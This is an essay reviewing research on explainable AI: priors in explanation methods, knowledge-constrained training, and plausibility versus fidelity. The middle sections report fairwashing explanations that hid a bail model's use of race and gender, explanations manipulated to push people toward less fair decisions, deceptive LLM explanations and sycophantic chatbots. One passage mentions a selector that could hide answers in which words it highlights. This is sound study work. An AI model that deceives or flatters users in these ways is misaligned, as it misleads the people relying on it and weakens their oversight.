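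In a simple case with 500 variants of the input and uncorrelated features on a standard scale, the formula in the thesis gives an unknown feature a weight of about $500w/(501+\lambda)$, where $w$ is the feature's true local effect. At $\lambda = 500$, the value used in the thesis's experiments, the explanation would show about half the true effect. An effect of −40k would appear as −20k simply because the reader had not heard of the feature.

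Jeyasothy justifies this by arguing that some features go together. If a high level of provitamin A makes vegetables orange, a model that relies on provitamin A in effect relies on colour too, so an explanation can mention the colour. This holds as long as the two occur together. If the model were shown an orange vegetable with little provitamin A, anyone using the colour explanation would predict the wrong response.

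The loss of fidelity varied greatly between datasets. KISM's penalty, which is mostly its error in imitating the model, was 3% higher than LIME's on the artificial data and 7% higher on data about Boston house prices. On the breast cancer data it was nearly three times LIME's, at 26.32 against 9.45. The one feature that the user knew rose from an average rank of 13 to between 8 and 9, which seems a small gain for the loss of fidelity.

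BayLIME goes further, because it accepts a prior estimate of each number. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, wanted to steady LIME's explanations, which vary from run to run, especially when there is time for only a hundred or so samples. BayLIME averages each result with what one knew beforehand. For a single feature, the estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{p_0\,\mu_0 + p_1\,\hat\beta_{data}}{p_0 + p_1}$$

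where $\mu_0$ is the prior estimate, $\hat\beta_{data}$ is the estimate from the new samples, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are their precisions. Precision is the reciprocal of the variance, so a more certain estimate counts for more. The precision of the new estimate grows in proportion to the number of samples.

Suppose the prior estimate is that the size of a house adds 50k to the prediction, with a precision of 1. A hundred samples from the model indicate that size subtracts 10k, with a precision of 4. Weighted by precision, the combined estimate is (50 × 1 − 10 × 4)/5, or +2k. An owner would read that size slightly raised the prediction, although the samples indicate that size lowered it. With 1,225 samples, the precision of the new evidence is 49 and the combined estimate is −8.8k. The estimate becomes negative above 125 samples, so whether the owner reads the correct direction could depend on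 how long the developer ran the program.

BayLIME therefore resembles the method Honegger warned against, but its priors are supposed to describe the model, not the housing market. Zhao and colleagues took them from explanations of similar cases, from other explanation methods and from tools that test a model for faults. They write that "we cannot rig a prior to get a result we like". But the formula does not enforce this, so a prior could come from the owner's opinion about houses as easily as from a test of the model.

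Priors did improve fidelity when used as intended. In one experiment, the prior came from Grad-CAM, a method that uses the internal workings of an image-recognition network, whereas LIME uses only its outputs. To check an explanation, the researchers removed the parts of an image it ranked as most important and observed how fast the network's confidence fell. They also did the reverse, adding the most important parts first. With roughly 100 to 400 samples, BayLIME did better on average than LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM alone.

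Another experiment had a known right answer because the researchers explained networks with a hidden trigger, a small patch that makes the network misclassify any image containing it. LIME's explanations overlapped with the true trigger by 0.385 for one type of attack and 0.599 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. BayLIME raised these figures to 0.406 and 0.637 by using a prior from a detection tool whose own overlap was only 0.000 and 0.150. The gains are small, but surprisingly, even such a poor prior helped. In the example Zhao and colleagues show, the tool missed the trigger completely but pointed to a spot close by.

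The improvement in consistency is easier to achieve and proves less. Across 200 repeated explanations of the same case, BayLIME with an informative prior ranked the features more consistently than LIME when there were few samples. Without an informative prior, it did no better than LIME. A prior also made the explanations less sensitive to how wide a neighbourhood LIME considers. But a prior has these effects whether or not it is true, because it stays the same from run to run. Zhao and colleagues concede that a bad prior could make the explanation "consistently and robustly bad". Even a prior taken in good faith from the explanations of similar houses shifts the estimate in the wrong direction for the one house on the street where size lowers the prediction.

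### Changing the model

Developers can avoid misreporting a model by training it to fit the listener's belief. The simplest tool is a monotonicity constraint, which requires the prediction never to fall, or never to rise, as a given feature increases while the others stay fixed. For example, a larger size can never lower the predicted price. Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2012) argue in *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints* that learning algorithms need more of this kind of knowledge when data are scarce, because it reduces the number of models the algorithm has to consider.

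A medical example is *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study of prostate cancer. The researchers asked clinicians which features should affect the prediction in only one direction, checked whether the model behaved that way, and added the clinicians' answers to the training as constraints. They looked for violations in partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one feature. Because these plots show averages, they can miss exceptions. If greater size raised the prediction for 950 houses and lowered it for 50, the average would probably still rise smoothly.

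Constraints can make a model more acceptable to experts. In *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases* (1997), the computer scientists Michael Pazzani and Subramani Mani and the neurologist William Rodman Shankle considered what makes patterns found in large databases understandable to people. Pazzani's research with medical experts compared rules that a program had learned with and without monotonicity constraints. On average, the experts were more willing to use the constrained rules, which were at least as accurate as the others. This is better evidence for Molnar's point about prior beliefs than most of the psychological research, since it concerns agreement with what people know about a subject. It also involves no deception, because the rules are the model and an expert who reads them sees exactly how it makes its predictions.

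Some knowledge is about what should not matter. A dermatologist knows that a coloured sticker beside a mole has no bearing on whether the mole is cancerous. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, showed how to teach a neural network this kind of thing. Someone marks the irrelevant parts of each training example, and the training then minimises

$$\underbrace{\sum_{n,k} -y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \lambda_1\underbrace{\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

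The first term penalizes wrong predictions in the usual way, and the last is a standard limit on the size of the network's parameters $\theta$. In the middle term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ is irrelevant to example $n$ and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the prediction would change if that feature changed slightly, so this term penalizes any sensitivity to irrelevant features.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network relied on the square and got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers penalised the network for responding to the square, its test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same kind of network reached on ordinary digits.

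Skin images provide a less artificial test. In one public collection, about half of the harmless moles have a coloured patch beside them and none of the cancerous ones do, so a network can learn that a patch means no cancer. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, penalised the network for giving the patches any importance. Its AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.89 on test images without patches, and from 0.93 to 0.94 on the full test set, where relying on patches still helps.

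The same researchers tried Ross's penalty on this task, and it made the network much worse, with an AUC of 0.75 on the images without patches. This may be partly because memory limits forced them to train it on small batches. Still, both methods used the same correct knowledge, so correct knowledge does not guarantee that a method of building it in will work.

These methods also depend on the accuracy of the explanations they penalise, which Rieger and colleagues assume. If the explanation method misses a way the network uses the patches, training could reduce their measured importance while the network goes on using them. The explanation would then wrongly suggest that the network ignores the patches. Testing on images without patches guards against this because it measures predictions without relying on an explanation.

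Knowledge can enter even earlier, during model development. In *Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI*, Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2025) have experts help structure the data at that stage, then use the experts' knowledge again when generating explanations. They do not alter the algorithms for either step.

### Does agreement with beliefs cost accuracy?

When the prior knowledge is true, the measured results do not support Molnar's expectation that making a model consistent with people's prior beliefs would probably reduce its performance drastically. Pazzani's constrained rules lost no accuracy, and the networks built by Ross and colleagues and by Rieger and colleagues gained some when the penalty worked.

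The same data often allow many equally good models. Ross and colleagues trained a network, identified the features it relied on most, then trained another with a penalty for using those features, and repeated this several times. Accuracy mostly stayed high on three datasets even as the networks relied on quite different features, though test accuracy was unstable on one dataset. If several models predict about equally well, developers can choose the one that agrees with an expert and lose very little accuracy.

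True prior knowledge can also reduce the amount of data a model needs. In an artificial task with tiny coloured images, a network could succeed by checking either the four corners or three pixels in the top row. When Ross and colleagues penalised it for using anything but the corners, it reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without guidance. But forbidding a useful pattern can lower accuracy. When they penalised the corners instead, the network had to learn the harder rule, and its accuracy fell unless it had enough examples.

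However, the experiments tested constraints under favorable conditions. In several, the researchers had planted a misleading clue or already knew about one, so removing it was bound to help on suitable test data. None built in a popular but false belief, which is the case that matters most for Molnar's worry. Rieger and colleagues warn that wrong explanations would produce a wrong model. Ross and colleagues found that when they made the penalty too large, the network did no better than guessing.

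Overall accuracy may not reveal the errors that a constraint introduces. Suppose a house price model is off by 30k on average, and adding a rule that size never lowers a price raises its predictions for 50 unusual houses out of 1,000 by 10k each. Even if all 50 changes are mistakes, the average error rises by only 500, to 30.5k. A developer would barely notice, and might reasonably report that the constraint did not reduce accuracy.

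A loss of measured accuracy is sometimes misleading. A pneumonia model forced to treat asthma as a danger would fit the old hospital records less well but would be safer for deciding who needs care. A developer who chose a model by its accuracy on those records would therefore pick the wrong one.

For the 50 unusual houses, though, the market contradicts the belief. Each owner gets a prediction 10k too high, and only the sale price would show the mistake, because a faithful explanation would match both the model and the owner's belief.

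## Do users trust the wrong model when its explanation matches their expectations?

Changing a model to fit people's beliefs also changes its predictions. A developer can more easily leave a bad model alone and change only its explanation, hoping people will accept a model they would otherwise reject. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) tested whether this works, using a model that predicts which defendants are safe to release on bail. American judges should release a defendant before trial only if they believe the person will not flee or commit another crime.

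### A bail model that used race and gender

The study began with 47 law students, all of whom knew at least something about bail decisions. Each marked which of the 37 features in a set of court records should count towards a prediction and which should not. They most wanted to leave out race and gender, and most wanted to include past jail terms and past failures to appear in court.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring jail terms and missed court dates. It made correct predictions for 83% of the defendants in the test data. To explain it, they adapted MUSE, which searches for a short set of if-then rules that reproduces a model's predictions. Their version could exclude certain features and give a set of rules a higher score for each wanted feature it included. KICE similarly favours familiar features, but its makers wanted to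 help users understand a model, not to win approval for a bad one.

Next, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
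| First explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

The model was the same in every row. The students' written reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the explanations, even though the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

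Each group had only about ten people, so 9.1% is presumably one student in eleven, and 70% is seven in ten. A gap that wide is unlikely to be luck, but the gap between 70% and 88% could be due to one or two people. So there is good evidence that removing the features students objected to persuaded them, but only weak evidence that adding the features they expected persuaded any more of them. Adding those features certainly wasn't enough while race and gender were still included.

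The homeowner's belief about size concerned the market and could be false. The students' belief was about what a bail model ought to use, and few people would tell them to give it up. The explanations misled them by suggesting that the model met their standard. A critic of coherence with prior beliefs therefore can't rely only on the argument that listeners' beliefs are wrong.

### Why high fidelity gave no protection

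All three explanations had a fidelity of at least 97%, which sounds as though they must have described the model well. But Lakkaraju and Bastani measured fidelity by comparing outputs. If $B$ is the model and $E$ is the explanation, treated as a set of rules that makes its own predictions, the disagreement between them is

$$L(E,B)=\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\big[\ell(E(x),B(x))\big]$$

where $\ell$ is 1 if the two make different predictions for an input $x$ and 0 if they make the same one. The average covers the kinds of input that occur in the data, and fidelity is $1-L(E,B)$. Two sets of rules can make the same predictions for different reasons, and this measure can't tell them apart.

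Lakkaraju and Bastani use two features to prove that an explanation can match all of a model's predictions on the data and still name the wrong feature. Let $x_1$ be a feature that users want the model to use and $x_2$ one that they want it not to use, and suppose the two are equal for every person in the data. The model predicts 1 whenever $x_2 \geq 0$. An explanation that predicts 1 whenever $x_1 \geq 0$ matches the model for every person, so its fidelity is perfect, even though the model doesn't use $x_1$. The two rules would give different predictions for an input with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, but the data contain no such person.

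Real features rarely match exactly, but a postcode, for example, can reveal a lot about someone's race. A second theorem covers these cases. Call a model or an explanation "acceptable" if it includes the wanted features and leaves out the unwanted ones. If users would reject $B$ after seeing how it works, a misleading explanation of it exists whenever

$$L(E,B)+2\epsilon_R+\epsilon_A\leq\epsilon_+$$

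- $L(E,B)$ is how often the model disagrees with its best explanation, which may use any feature.
- $\epsilon_R=L(B_+,B)$ is how often the model disagrees with $B_+$, the best acceptable model. It is small if the other features can stand in for race and gender.
- $\epsilon_A=L(E_+,B_+)-L(E',B_+)$ compares two explanations of $B_+$. $E_+$ is the best acceptable one and $E'$ is the best of any kind, so the difference is the fidelity lost by insisting on an acceptable explanation. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, but the proof needs this one.)
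- $\epsilon_+$ is the most disagreement that a user will tolerate.

The proof bounds how often the misleading explanation, $E_+$, disagrees with the model $B$. It uses the fact that two sets of predictions cannot disagree more often than the sum of their disagreement rates with a third. $E_+$ therefore disagrees with $B$ at most $\epsilon_R$ more often than it disagrees with $B_+$. It disagrees with $B_+$ at most $\epsilon_A$ more often than $E$ does, and $E$ disagrees with $B_+$ at a rate of at most $L(E,B)+\epsilon_R$. If the best explanation disagrees with the model in 1% of cases, $\epsilon_R$ is 3% and $\epsilon_A$ is 1%, then $E_+$ disagrees with the model in at most 8% of cases. Anyone who tolerates 10% would then accept an explanation that hides the features they object to.

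The theorem assumes that people trust a model whenever its explanation is acceptable and has high enough fidelity. This assumption is crude, but it fits the students' answers fairly well. In their case, hiding race and gender lowered fidelity only from 98.9% to 98.2%, so a stricter fidelity requirement would hardly have helped. Critics call this use of explanations, to make an unfair model look fair, "fairwashing".

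Asking questions may help more. The six remaining students could query the model through MUSE, for example about how it treats defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, and this approach depends on a tool that gives accurate answers and a user who thinks to ask about race.

### Explanations with no connection to the model

Lakkaraju and Bastani had to ask people which features they wanted to see. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) showed that a model can learn what sways people from their decisions. Li and Yin recorded how 272 participants responded to an AI's recommendations and explanations in four tasks, such as guessing whether someone earns more than $50,000 or whether a defendant will reoffend. They then trained a small neural network to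 predict those responses, and its predictions were correct 65% to 79% of the time.

To influence new participants, Li and Yin chose a target decision for each case, such as that a man earns more than $50,000 and a woman earns less. They started with random numbers beside the features and adjusted them until the network predicted that a person would make the target decision. The only other requirement was that the numbers add up to support the AI's actual recommendation. The method did not require access to the AI, so the numbers did not have to reflect anything about how it worked.

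In three of the four tasks, participants who saw these explanations made significantly less fair decisions, on one of the two measures of fairness, than those who saw LIME or SHAP explanations. Yet they did not rate the altered explanations significantly lower for transparency, usefulness or agreement with their own reasoning. When Li and Yin used the same technique to steer people towards decisions that were probably correct, accuracy improved in three tasks. That is a better use of the technique, but a developer who judged explanations only by the decisions people make would count these explanations as a success even though they were still made up.

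In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) tested a classifier that guessed at random and was wrong half the time. Their 162 participants judged whether a person had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day, or whether water was safe to drink, all hard to check without expertise. Each participant answered, saw the classifier's prediction, and could then change their answer. Some also saw an explanation drawn from similar cases in the data, for example that 86% of people with similar values had a low risk of stroke. These figures were real but unrelated to how the classifier had reached its prediction.

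When participants had first disagreed with the classifier, those shown explanations had about 2.2 times the odds of switching to its answer, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from just over 1 to 4.6. Participants shown explanations were also more confident in their final answers and reported more trust in the system. Explanations doubled the odds of a higher confidence rating, while the classifier's agreement with a participant's first answer raised them almost tenfold. The classifier was guessing, so its agreement was no evidence that an answer was right, but participants had no easy way to find that out. Their added confidence would have been reasonable if the classifier had been competent.

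### When plausible explanations fail

An earlier experiment by some of the researchers behind the graduation study had a different result. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked 80 people whether past Eurovision songs had come first or last. Participants read the lyrics, heard 20 seconds of each song and answered. They then saw the predictions of a supposed AI, which was right half the time. Half of the participants also saw a fluent explanation of each prediction, written by ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to treat a randomly chosen line of the lyrics as the main reason.

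Participants switched in only about 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, whether or not they saw explanations. Seven people with explanations and ten without switched at least once. Those with explanations thought the AI less likely to predict the next winner but reported slightly more trust in it, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. None of these differences was statistically significant, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire.

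Participants probably resisted because they had better evidence than the AI. They had heard the music and were already right about two thirds of the time, while the AI, as they understood it, knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics. They might have found an explanation reasonable and still trusted their own ears. It is less likely that they saw through the explanations, since most of those who commented found them at least somewhat plausible, and no one pointed out that some mentioned the singer's delivery, which the AI supposedly had no information about. The stroke and water questions gave people much less to rely on. In that experiment, participants who had no confidence in their first answer switched in 71% of cases without an explanation and 87% with one, while fully confident participants switched in 10% and 14%.

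Explanations can also mislead people about the world. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate statements, including news headlines, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after feedback from an AI. Labelling a false headline as true raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation from the language model GPT-3 raised it by another 0.32. Labelling a true headline as false lowered belief in it by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

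Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, perhaps partly because honest explanations more often confirmed what people already thought. Explanations of false headlines were less convincing when their reasons did not support the conclusion. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. However, they rated their knowledge after seeing the feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel well informed.

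### Language models that agree with the user

These experiments did not tailor explanations to each person's opinions, but chatbots routinely do. Researchers call it sycophancy when a language model agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. If a homeowner tells a chatbot that extra size never lowers a home's price and a neighbour tells it the opposite, each may get an equally fluent argument for their own view.

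A model's reasoning can be as sycophantic as its answers. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examines the written reasoning of a small open model after users had suggested wrong answers. It identifies 1,462 sentences that did most to lead the model to agree, and classifies 41% of them as plausible-sounding but incorrect reasoning. Another 22% treated the user's suggestion as settled. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) covers cases where a user stated a false belief about a question the model was unsure of. In these cases, the models Qwen and Doubao were both more likely to adopt the false belief with reasoning switched on than off. With reasoning on, Qwen adopted it 56% of the time and Doubao 40%.

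One proposed cause is that people put less effort into checking answers they expected. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which users examine an answer more closely the further it is from what they expected. An AI can then look most reliable by moving its answers towards the user's expectations, where the user is less likely to notice mistakes. The assumption about users is realistic, since people in the graduation study spent little time on explanations that agreed with them.

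### Does sycophancy harm accuracy or trust?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions were deceptive or illegal. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a personal conflict and repair the relationship. The 2025 preprint reports that participants also trusted the sycophantic model's competence and integrity more.

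*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model that differed only in their instructions. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, one was mildly sycophantic, one was strongly sycophantic, and one had no special instructions. All four scored 53% to 54% on a general knowledge test. In another test, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the one with no special instructions 60%, the mildly sycophantic one 45%, and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

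Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, people rated their trust in the accuracy-first version at 3.73 on average, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version. They also found it less respectful than any of the others. Their confidence in their own opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary version, though about the same share of people changed their opinion in every group.

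These results do not show that people prefer wrong answers, because the researchers measured accuracy and trust in different tasks, and the accuracy-first version may have lost trust because of its tone rather than its disagreement with users. The two sycophantic versions did not earn more trust than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views more than 70% of the time on all three tests of agreement.

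Sycophancy can also prevent people from learning. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices took a quiz before and after solving technical problems with a chatbot's help. The less sycophantic of two chatbots corrected, or at least weakened, more of their wrong beliefs.

The largest study of decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), is more reassuring. It gave about 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing money, estimating a tax bill and sharing money with a stranger. Participants stated which way they were leaning, and most then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it. The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chatbot. Of the 249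 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that they would move further apart.

In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Participants became more confident too, and here the gain in accuracy partly justified it. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less than the ordinary one did, but it did not drive them further apart than having no chatbot. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, so like Naveed and Fain's participants, they showed no preference for extra agreement.

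Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning. Opinions also converged more when the chatbot gave a greater share of opposing arguments and stated more facts. Facts also mattered in an experiment described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain mainly by presenting one-sided facts, while validation mostly made the conversations more enjoyable. Participants tended to see these chatbots as unbiased and the ones that disagreed with them as highly biased.

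So a chatbot that praises the homeowner's judgement but mentions that large houses on the street are expensive to heat may do him little harm. He can discount the flattery if he notices it. A neutral-sounding explanation that leaves out size could mislead him more, because he cannot correct for a fact he never sees. The bail explanations misled the students in the same way, by leaving out race and gender.

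Users may be swayed by a model that agrees with them even when they notice that it is doing so. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot without reducing its effect on them. The outcomes included how sure people were that they had been right in a personal conflict and whether they intended to apologise. People may find it harder to discount agreement on such questions than on a tax bill, where they can check the sum.

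## Should explanations be scored by how well they match human reasoning?

Lakkaraju and Bastani made their bail explanations misleading on purpose, but researchers can favour similar explanations by accident when they compare explanation methods. Many give a higher score to the method whose output looks more like the reasons people would give. Over time they keep only the methods whose output matches human reasoning, even if nobody has built a belief into any of them.

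Researchers call this likeness plausibility. Some measure it by asking people how convincing an explanation is. Others ask people to mark the parts of an input that justify the answer, and compare these with the parts the explanation highlights. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of HateExplain, a benchmark for which annotators highlighted the text behind their own decisions. A common measure of the overlap is intersection over union:

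$$\text{IoU}(A,H)=\frac{|A\cap H|}{|A\cup H|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of words or pixels that the explanation highlights, $H$ is the set that people marked, and the bars denote the size of a set. The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they do not overlap.

Suppose a model detects pneumonia in chest X-rays by reading a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, because that hospital had most of the pneumonia patients in the training data. A radiologist marks 2,000 pixels of diseased lung, and each explanation is scored by dividing the number of pixels that both it and the radiologist marked by the number that either marked. An accurate map of what the model used covers the 400 pixels of the tag and none of the lung, so it scores 0. Another method highlights 2,200 pixels over the lung, 1,800 of which the radiologist also marked. Together they cover 2,400 pixels, so this map scores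 1,800/2,400, or 0.75. Anyone who chooses a method by this score will choose the one that leaves out the tag.

The lung map might not depend on the model at all. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, describe research by Adebayo and colleagues showing that maps explaining image models can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using the model. A person who expects the model to look at the object may mistake those outlines for an explanation.

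### How common is the practice?

Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers, published between 2014 and 2020, that introduced an explanation method. About a third offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked reasonable, and about a fifth tested the method with users. To encourage more thorough testing, the review sets out twelve properties of a good explanation. One is coherence with the user's prior knowledge and expectations. Correctness, the review's term for fidelity, is a separate property. Others include compactness, consistency and controllability.

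In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) report that 68 of the review's 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation used plausibility.

When asked, people give coherence with their prior beliefs a much lower priority than fidelity. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 people with investment experience rate twelve criteria on a five-point scale, for uses such as making decisions and auditing a model. Fidelity ranked first (an average of 4.31) and coherence tenth (3.46). The investors rated coherence somewhat higher than the experts did (3.71 against 3.23), but both groups ranked it tenth. These are stated preferences, though. The law students in the bail study would probably have put fidelity first too, yet most of them trusted a bad model once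 its explanation left out race and gender.

### Plausible and faithful are different things

In 2020, the computer scientists Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argued that researchers should assess plausibility separately from faithfulness, their word for fidelity. Their reason, according to Nauta and colleagues, was that a plausible explanation does not necessarily reflect how the model reasoned. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) cites Jacovi and Goldberg's later definition, under which an explanation is plausible if it makes a prediction convincing, even if the prediction is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful. It adds that treating plausibility as a mark of quality might encourage deception. Surveys such as *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) still repeat the warning.

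Fidelity is not enough either, as Jacovi and Goldberg themselves showed in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). They discuss models in which a selector highlights some words in a text and a predictor makes its prediction from those words alone. The highlighted words are therefore an accurate record of what the predictor received. But the selector could determine the answer itself and encode it in its choice of words, for example by highlighting the start of a film review if it is positive and the end if it is negative. The highlighted words would then look meaningless to the user.

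To see whether this could happen, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another model to guess the predictions from the positions of the highlighted words, without seeing the words themselves. For film reviews, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time, it was right 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another. This result does not prove that the systems used such a code, but nothing in their design prevents it. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that an explanation should also work the way its readers assume it does. This is a kind of agreement with the listener, but it concerns how to read a highlight. A reader can expect highlighted words to matter for their meaning without having any opinion about the film.

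### The case against scoring plausibility

Jin and colleagues recommend against using plausibility either to evaluate explanation methods or to improve them. They accept that plausible explanations are easier to understand, but point out other ways to make an explanation clear. In one example, a model recognises a bee by the flowers around it. A coloured patch over the flowers is puzzling, because a person would look at the insect. With a caption explaining that the model relied on the flowers, the viewer understands at once, even though the reason is no more plausible. Researchers who select explanations for plausibility may never try adding such a caption.

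Jin and colleagues argue that plausibility does not show how a model works, although some researchers hope it does. A plausibility score compares the explanation with what people marked, while a fidelity score compares it with the model. For a given explanation, the plausibility score adds no information about fidelity. Researchers often treat human reasons as the right answer because the model's real reasons are hard to find, but this assumes that the model reasons as people do, when the explanation was supposed to show how it reasons. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the same objection, noting that people's prior knowledge is independent of the model.

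Another reason to score explanations this way is that training for plausibility can improve predictions. Jin and colleagues agree, but they attribute the improvement to changes in the model, not in the explanation method. Ross and colleagues, for example, penalised a network for using a misleading grey square, which changed the network but not the method of explaining it. If only the explanation method changes, explanations become more plausible for wrong predictions as well as right ones.

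Jin and colleagues think this eventually makes users lose trust in the system. A plausible explanation makes a doctor more likely to trust a prediction, but if the prediction turns out to be wrong, she may stop trusting the whole system. They base this on general theories of trust and did not follow any users over time. Some doctors might never discover the mistake and keep trusting the system. Jin and colleagues answer that trust gained this way is unethical because it leaves people open to manipulation.

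All this rests on the assumption that someone who gives good reasons is probably right, which works fairly well between people. Most explanation methods include nothing to make it true. Jin and colleagues therefore define a misleading explanation as a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction.

The definition helps a doctor decide whether to accept a diagnosis, but it leaves out some explanations that mislead in the ordinary sense. If the X-ray model relies on the tag and happens to be right, the map over the lung misrepresents how the model works but does not count as misleading. An accurate map does count as misleading if another model uses the lung itself and gets the diagnosis wrong. Jin and colleagues recommend also testing for fidelity, which would catch the false map.

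### When can a person with AI outperform both?

Two theorems support their argument. They concern a doctor who either accepts the AI's suggestion or ignores it and decides alone. Let $h$ be the doctor's accuracy alone and $m$ the AI's. She accepts a share $t$ of the AI's right suggestions and a share $f$ of its wrong ones. If she is equally accurate on every kind of case, the accuracy of the two together is

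$$mt + h\,\big[m(1-t)+(1-m)(1-f)\big]$$

The first theorem covers explanations that are equally plausible whether the AI is right or wrong. The doctor then accepts the same share $p$ of its right and wrong suggestions, and the formula reduces to $pm+(1-p)h$. This is a weighted average of the AI's accuracy $m$ and her own accuracy $h$, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. If she is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and she accepts 90% of its suggestions, together they are right 79% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone.

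The second theorem gives the conditions for outperforming both. With $r$ as the doctor's odds of being right divided by the AI's, they work out as

$$t > rf \quad\text{and}\quad 1-t < r(1-f)$$

If the doctor and the AI are equally accurate, $r$ is 1, and she only needs to accept right suggestions more often than wrong ones. In the example, $r$ is 0.58. If she still accepts 90% of the right suggestions, she has to accept fewer than 83% of the wrong ones, which is a modest requirement. If she accepts half of the wrong ones, the team's accuracy rises to 84.6%.

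The conclusions are only as good as the assumptions about the doctor. The first theorem assumes that her decision to accept the AI's suggestion depends only on how plausible the explanation is, but real doctors also know something about their own strengths. Suppose she is always right on one half of the scans and right on only 40% of the other half, for 70% overall. She ignores the AI on the scans she is sure of and follows it on the others. If the AI is right on 80% of each half, the team is right 90% of the time without any explanations, although she accepts exactly half of the right suggestions and half of the wrong ones. The people who judged stroke risk and rainfall behaved rather like her, switching to the classifier's answer far more often when they were unsure of their own.

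The other weak point is that people and models may find the same cases difficult. If the doctor is wrong about every scan that the AI gets wrong, rejecting its bad suggestions gains her nothing, and the 84.6% falls to 79%. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the user is simplified, since real users may weigh the AI's opinion along with others instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. Their simulation agreed with the second theorem, but it used the same model of the user.

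So teamwork is still possible when the plausibility of explanations is unrelated to whether the AI is right, but the explanations contribute nothing to it. A hospital that must leave the final decision to a doctor might still be glad to move from 70% to 79%, but it could get that improvement by telling her how accurate the AI is.

### What the medical data show

Jin and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours on 25 scans. The surgeons gave a first opinion, saw the AI's answer with a map of the important regions, and then gave a final opinion. They also rated, from 0 to 10, how closely the map matched their own clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 decisions in which the surgeon's final opinion agreed with the AI, and 3.82 for the 95 in which it didn't.

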